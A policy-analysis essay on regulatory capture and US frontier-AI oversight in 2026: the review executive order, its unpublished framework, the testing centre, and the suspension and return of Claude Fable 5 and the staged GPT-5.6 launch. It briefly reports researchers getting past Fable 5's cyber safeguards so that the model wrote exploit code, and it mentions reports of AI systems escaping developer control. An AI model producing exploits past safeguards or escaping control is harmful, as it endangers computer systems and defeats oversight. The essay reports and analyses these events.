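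The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada took similar action.

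Boeing couldn't certify the MAX against the FAA's wishes, but as the applicant it acted as a gatekeeper, controlling much of what the FAA knew when it decided. The FAA could have asked more questions, and the committee criticizes it for not doing so and for poor communication between its offices. But officials can't easily ask about a test they have never heard of. A regulator that relied on AI developers to choose which test results it saw would have the same problem.

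In a survey Boeing carried out in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey suggests why someone paid by the applicant might raise a concern only internally, though it doesn't show that pressure caused any particular omission.

The committee also reports cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing and overruled the agency's own specialists, even though the specialists had the relevant information. One case concerned protecting the 787 from lightning. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much certification to industry.

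The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff also knew about the crashes when they wrote it, which makes the ignored warnings stand out from many others that may have come to nothing. Still, the report's account of the June 2013 meeting rests on Boeing's own records. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, and the committee itself says that not all the representatives' omissions broke them. This is more troubling for anyone designing an approval body, because following the rules would not have been enough to give the FAA the facts it needed.

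### Capture, proof and reputation

The House staff called the FAA's conduct "regulatory capture". The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed and run for their own benefit. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and support prices. In return, the industry can offer politicians votes and money.

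Stigler's argument relies on an imbalance in what each side has at stake. Suppose a rule on seed potatoes costs each of 10 million households $1 a year and brings five seed firms an extra $2 million each. Each firm has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while no household will spend more than $1 to oppose it. Stigler looked for this pattern in US states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers used more trucks, and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete. In 1976 another economist, Sam Peltzman, refined the theory by having politicians weigh support from producers against support from consumers, so that an industry seldom gets everything it wants.

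Critics thought scholars had become too ready to see capture wherever a regulator pleased an industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss asked for stricter proof. Someone who alleges capture should state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss add that capture can be partial, and that a partly captured regulator may still leave the public better off than no regulator, so the remedy need not be to abolish it.

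Carpenter had already explained regulators' behavior differently in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. He argued that officials protect their agency's standing with the groups that matter to it, including scientists, doctors, companies, legislators and patients. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, everyone can see the mistake and the agency can't fully undo it. Patients who die while waiting for a good drug are harder to identify, so officials tend to be cautious. They move faster when patients organize and draw attention to the harm caused by waiting, as AIDS campaigners did in the late 1980s.

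The reputation account can explain some patterns that look like capture. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter modelled a regulator that learns about products over time and responds to political pressure, and showed that established firms could do better than newcomers without having captured it. The Plant Authority might approve crops from a familiar seed firm sooner because it has checked that firm's data many times. A newcomer would lose sales whether or not the authority had been captured, but under the reputation account it could improve its chances by building a record of reliable data.

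The patent findings fit Stigler's theory best, though he was mainly concerned with politicians who serve a whole industry. Here the favour goes to a particular law firm, and the likely reward is a job for the examiner. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the fall in citations is reasonable evidence that the public got worse patents, and the pattern is consistent across many decisions. Evidence of intent is missing, because nobody has shown that the firms asked for leniency or offered jobs in return for it. The harsher SEC prosecutors fit the reputation account better, if that account covers the careers of individuals as well as the standing of agencies.

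In the Boeing case the evidence of intent is much stronger, since the company's own records show employees planning to play down MCAS to avoid cost and scrutiny. But an agency misled into approving something has not necessarily skewed its judgement in the industry's favour. The better evidence for capture is the decisions in which managers overruled specialists who knew the facts, and the committee would need to show that these were a steady pattern with no good technical explanation. The reputation account fits what happened after the crashes, when the FAA's standing was at risk and it kept the MAX grounded for at least 18 months. It can also explain the earlier leniency if the FAA then cared most about its standing with manufacturers and their allies in Congress. This flexibility weakens the theory, because a researcher who chooses the audience after seeing the decision can explain almost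 anything.

The rush of FDA drug approvals just before deadlines fits the reputation account better than Stigler's, since missing targets threatened the agency's standing as well as its fees. Biogen's Alzheimer's drug is harder to classify. The company's many private contacts with the FDA are consistent with capture, but patients badly wanted a treatment, and approving the drug against the advisers' views put the agency's scientific reputation at risk. One approval also can't show the steady pattern that capture requires. Stone's account of the IMF fits neither theory closely, since the pressure he describes comes from the Fund's most powerful member government, which has its own reasons for wanting a loan approved.

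## How the terms of the US frontier model review were set

No federal law requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier AI model. The US government reviews a model before release only if the developer agrees or officials find some other law to use. Because there was no licence application to delay, people who wanted to influence the review in 2026 bargained over its terms, such as how long the government would have a model to itself and who else would get early access.

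A developer that declines a voluntary review can still release its model, unlike Tarn with its potato. While the terms were unsettled, developers that wanted no review had the advantage.

### The cancelled signing

Federal interest grew after Anthropic built Mythos Preview, a model that can carry out cyberattacks. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, held two meetings about such models, one with technology companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) attributes this to two unnamed sources. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that some officials publicly compared their idea to an "FDA for AI".

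The draft executive order that followed was much milder because participation was voluntary for developers. On 20 May the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign it the next afternoon. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he disliked "certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes a fuller account from an unnamed official, who said that David Sacks, an investor who had previously run AI policy at the White House, telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials and "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly said that some in the industry feared a voluntary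 review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China catch up.

Only the postponement and the president's stated reason are on the record. The unnamed official is the only source for Sacks's call. Lennett also names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as part of an overnight pressure campaign, but quotes nobody who took part in it. Neither account includes a confirmation or denial from Sacks, Musk or Zuckerberg. The accounts also disagree about who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted" (doomers are people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe). Lennett attributes the phrase to Sacks, while Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute it to a source who was explaining Trump's decision.

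If the official is right, Sacks passes the first test for an informal veto, because he had no legal power to refuse an executive order. The second test is whether the president would have signed without the call. The White House had sent the invitations only the day before, which suggests that he would have. But one source said that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading. He also signed nearly the same text 12 days later, and nothing shows that he waited for Sacks's consent. The call looks more like a delay that reopened the bargaining than a veto.

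Others were pressing the president in the opposite direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and days before the ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement had asked for mandatory testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without the order, officials would still have gained access to models through private deals, on terms that changed from case to case. The two lawyers were not neutral, since Frazier had earlier proposed a similar testing period with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser.

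### What changed between the draft and the order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 privately on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the order as nearly identical to the leaked draft Politico published on 22 May. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts and found two notable differences.

The larger change was to the length of the review. The draft gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, so they got most of the cut they sought, although nobody has shown that their lobbying, or Sacks's call, caused the change.

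A shorter window also means the government has fewer models to test at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had gone through a full 90-day review, the government would have had about six models under review at any time. With a 30-day review, it would have had two, and with a 14-day review, about one. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, also doubted that the government had enough staff for the longer window. So part of the industry's request made practical sense, though testers may miss more when they have less time per model.

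The second difference was in whom officials had to consult. The draft required them to consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The signed order requires them to consult the Commerce Secretary "through" that director. This puts a cabinet member between the White House and the scientists who know most about testing models, though it doesn't give the secretary a veto.

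Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks won the battle over delay but "lost the war", because the government still sets the standard for which models count and helps choose who gets them early.

Both texts include a disclaimer about licensing. Under the signed version, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing "in this section" may be read as authorizing a mandatory licence for new models. This is narrower than the explicit ban on an "FDA for AI" that Lennett takes it to be, because officials can still rely on other laws, and a later section preserves every power that departments already have. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law in a way that led to the withdrawal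 of two Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.

Critics disagreed about whether the review was really voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use it to gain control over other parts of AI development. Both could turn out to be right, because a legally voluntary scheme can still be hard to refuse if the government running it also controls exports and buys AI systems.

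### How a model moves through the review

The order first required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop, within 60 days, a classified benchmarking process to test how well models can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

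Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. The developer can't work this out alone, because the threshold is classified and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order is also slightly unclear about who answers, because its sentence about the NSA's director could apply to the threshold alone or to each model as well. Either way, whoever runs the tests becomes a gatekeeper, much as NIAID's staff did when they decided which virus experiments met the definition for outside review.

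If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for its trade secrets. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", organizations that get the model before everyone else so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to these partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If officials took three weeks to decide that a model was covered, kept it for 30 days and then agreed with the developer to give partners six weeks of early access, the public would wait 93 days. That is slightly longer than the whole window in the rejected draft, yet the government would have kept within its limit. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered and no maximum for the partners' early access. Similarly, OIRA's 90-day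 limit excludes the months before an agency is allowed to submit a rule.

Each step gives officials and developers something to bargain over. A developer that wants an early answer might accept a longer period with the partners, and one that wants a particular customer on the partner list might offer the testers more help. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that the power to help choose partners lets officials pick winners and losers, and that organizations left off the list may be less prepared for new cyberattacks. A developer or customer that thinks it was treated unfairly can't sue under the order, because its last section rules out any right enforceable in court.

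### The unpublished framework

The order left most practical details to a framework that officials had to design with AI developers by 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that only participating companies would get the details.

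*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. On 4 August, officials went over the finished version with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details.

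The order called for a framework designed "with AI developers", so consulting them was no abuse. They know best how long a test takes and what could leak during it. But the companies consulted also had a chance to shape rules that may later apply to rivals that were not. Outsiders had no chance to comment on the terms, whereas in the early lobbying that Yackee studied, the public could at least comment later on any rule the agency proposed.

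Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal bodies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued them on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies left out can't know why. The group also wanted to know which laws the review relied on. The secrecy is not in dispute. The unnamed White House official said in August that the framework was unclassified but that the administration had no duty to broadcast it.

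*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government had handed over 132 pages by 15 September, and called the disclosure very partial. That month the two sides reached an agreement about the remaining request. On 30 October the administration declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

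The details of the refusal come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a post on a small news blog that summarizes the government's letter and its index of withheld papers. The government withheld 30 records with 60 pages in all:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| The framework for covered models | 7 | 31 July 2026 |
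| A draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 |
| 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

The draft order is dated three days after the cancelled signing. The index describes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Officials were therefore still working on the legal basis while the signing was on hold. The draft might show whether anyone proposed the 30-day window at that stage, and at whose suggestion.

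The government gave several grounds for withholding the framework, including national security. That exemption covers only properly classified records, which seems to conflict with what the official said in August, that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it, or part of it, since then. For the emails, the government argued that the partner lists came from developers' confidential customer lists. This reason is easier to understand, since a rival could use such a list to find customers and a hacker could use it to choose targets.

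A government also has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. But Protect Democracy asked for the procedure, the terms and the names of those taking part, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Publishing the length of each step, for example, would do little to help a developer pass.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and the government was still refusing to release it on 30 October. As of 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

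### The testing centre's position

Before the executive order, CAISI tested models by agreement with developers and published some of its findings. In early May the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished the order. About a week after Trump signed it, people familiar with the matter said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order.

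Both claims appear in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the second claim but credits it to the Wall Street Journal, so it does not independently confirm it. A White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing and that the whole administration was working closely together.

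According to the same unnamed sources, some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and resented him for it. They had read the order as giving a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. It may have valued the centre's expertise, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer a familiar civilian tester, because analysts thought security officials might deem a model risky and slow its release.

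By autumn the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House had gained a say in running it by about April, before the draft order took the form that Trump refused to sign.

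In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the centre as weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre no longer publishes its research. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

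At the pace that Chilson described, the centre would have to test 24 models a year. Even its entire budget would come to only about $417,000 per model. With so little money, it would probably depend on developers for much of what it knows about a model, as the FAA depended on Boeing.

Critics of the new arrangement worry that the White House will politicize the centre's judgements or tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. This argument has some force, because the centre can't itself stop a release and its findings matter only if someone with power reads them.

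The evidence so far slightly favours the critics. The centre lost its ability to speak publicly in June, months before the reported change in who its staff answer to, and its budget had not grown by November. But nobody has shown that the White House altered or suppressed a finding to help a company. Such evidence would be hard to obtain now, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's published results with what the government did. An informal reporting line makes it even harder, since an instruction given in conversation may leave no record of who changed a conclusion or why.

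### The September accord

In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading AI companies to sign a voluntary safety accord. He called it "tremendous self-policing". In November, according to the Associated Press, the administration had still not explained how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

A timetable followed on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA reported it from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Each is also to announce a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these internal controls,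 and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor could help write better standards, but a company could also settle on standards it already meets. The companies also choose the auditors, so an auditor that wants to keep the work has a reason to avoid offending them. None of the dated commitments covers giving the government a model before release or waiting for its opinion, so the unpublished framework still governs both.

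## How access to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 was negotiated

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a powerful new model in June 2026, before officials had finished the framework for reviewing such releases. The companies had to negotiate with the government to find out what it would accept. An export-control order made Anthropic's models unavailable to users for almost three weeks. OpenAI then limited its launch to about 20 customers at the request of two White House offices.

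### Two earlier disputes

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models. It also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in Pentagon work. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that no US business had received that label before. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

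The second dispute was over who could use Mythos. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 US technology and financial companies so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. About 40 more US software companies followed. Anthropic consulted security agencies when choosing the members of this programme, Project Glasswing. By 1 May the press had reported that the government opposed adding more companies on the grounds that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

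Anthropic later gave officials a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite the Washington Post for this, and for officials' suspicion that one addition, a South Korean telecoms firm, had ties to China. Other accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm's access after the government asked.

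According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted the controls before anyone had found the flaw that later justified them.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing members could use it. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack.

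Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the company had told the government about the planned launch date several times and that the government did not object.

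Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks, and he did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

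At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios did not name them.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, cited an unspecified national security threat and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model and warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 pm both models were offline.

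### Whether the order was a last resort

Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, but in the same statement it said that it had seen a demonstration and reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. The company disputed the importance of the finding. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that every model in its own tests, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had also shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

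Officials say Anthropic would not listen. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who reportedly got the June order postponed, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government issued the order reluctantly. Nolan (2026) adds in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that senior officials told Politico the order was a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

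Anthropic could hardly have fixed the flaw in 90 minutes, since its new classifier wasn't ready until more than two weeks later. Its choice on Friday was whether to pause. A pause over the weekend would have let both sides examine the report, so Anthropic's refusal somewhat supports the officials' account. But withdrawing the model within 90 minutes, without a written reason, would also have shown officials that they could stop the next release by telephone.

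Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later support the official's explanation, because OpenAI had no quarrel of this kind with the administration.

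Semafor reported another possible reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the flaw Amazon found. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Politico's unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, but according to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy raised the flaw himself. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. It also makes its own AI models and could gain from a rival's trouble. These conflicting interests don't establish why Jassy spoke.

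His call may well have prompted the order, but it doesn't show that he held an informal veto. Nothing suggests that officials wanted his consent before they acted or before they let the models return.

### How a ban on foreign users reached everyone

Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter meant that Anthropic needed a licence before a German engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa, for example, could use Fable 5, just as if it had sent the model to Germany. A US citizen or lawful permanent resident in the same office could use it without a licence.

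Anthropic had no reliable way to determine users' nationality, because an American address or bank card doesn't reveal it. The letter took effect immediately and any mistake risked a penalty, so the company blocked access for everyone.

Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that many companies build models into their own software. Even if the German engineer never logged in to Fable 5, her employer's coding tool could send it requests for her. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control, on the model's files alone, could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

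Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send one without first publishing a draft or inviting comments. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but never one this broad. The letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

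Lawyers found several problems with Lutnick's restriction on foreigners' access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from all countries. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

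Even if the models are controlled technology, using one over the internet may not be an export. The user receives answers but never gets the model's weights, the numbers that would let someone run a copy. The Commerce Department had explained in a 2016 rule that technology is not released merely because someone could access it, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

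The department could reply that a rival can copy a model by collecting a great many of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of it. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that this argument would be enough, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it.

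Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal authority was at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But on that theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was in dispute. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. That suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

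Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". At least one firm, Legion Legaltech, sued over it on 23 June. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing, and a lawsuit might well have lasted longer than the order did.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had ended with the order still in force. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts think no developer can yet provide them. By 18 June the two sides were working on a deal, according to Politico.

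On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were, because they could approve a short list by name. It is harder to explain if their main worry was a hole in Fable 5's safeguards.

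Commerce lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and an older model answers those instead. Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at routine work, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, which discloses a tie to Amazon's board.

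Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the centre thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the order looks weaker. But White House officials had reportedly told the centre that month to stop publishing its assessments, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the centre thought.

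Reuters saw Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, and DW summarized it. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic's own announcement describes its undertakings in more detail:

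- It will give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and send officials its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
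- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this may have required little sacrifice from Anthropic. The company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. An agreed scale could help in the next dispute, since on 12 June the two sides had no common measure of the flaw's severity.

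Only the classifier dealt directly with the flaw Amazon had found. The promises about future models and computing power may well be useful to the public, but they go beyond repairing Fable 5. Anthropic was also in a poor position to wait, because it had filed to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could hang over the sale. That risk remains because Lutnick has the right to reimpose the controls.

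### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, although the release legally needed no approval. By the next day the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

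OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 companies. It had known that it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, which said that the partners' "participation has been shared with the government". This could mean that the company had simply sent officials a list. But Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer.

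OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept good tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It believed the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at carrying out complete attacks, but it accepted the limits as the surest route to a broad release within weeks. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

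CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who confirmed on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI its approval. Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Both statements could be true, because Fable 5 had been under a licence requirement and GPT-5.6 never was.

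The official was right about the law, since the two White House offices had no power to refuse the release, but the GPT-5.6 case still comes close to meeting both tests for an informal veto. OpenAI kept most customers waiting, against its stated preference, and announced the broad launch on the day of the reported clearance. It is unclear how much OpenAI would have staggered the release anyway. Nobody had to threaten the company, because it had watched Anthropic lose two models less than two weeks before the request became public. One person had told Axios after the Fable order that it created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House.

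The request also divided the president's allies. Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, now warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### Who chooses the early users

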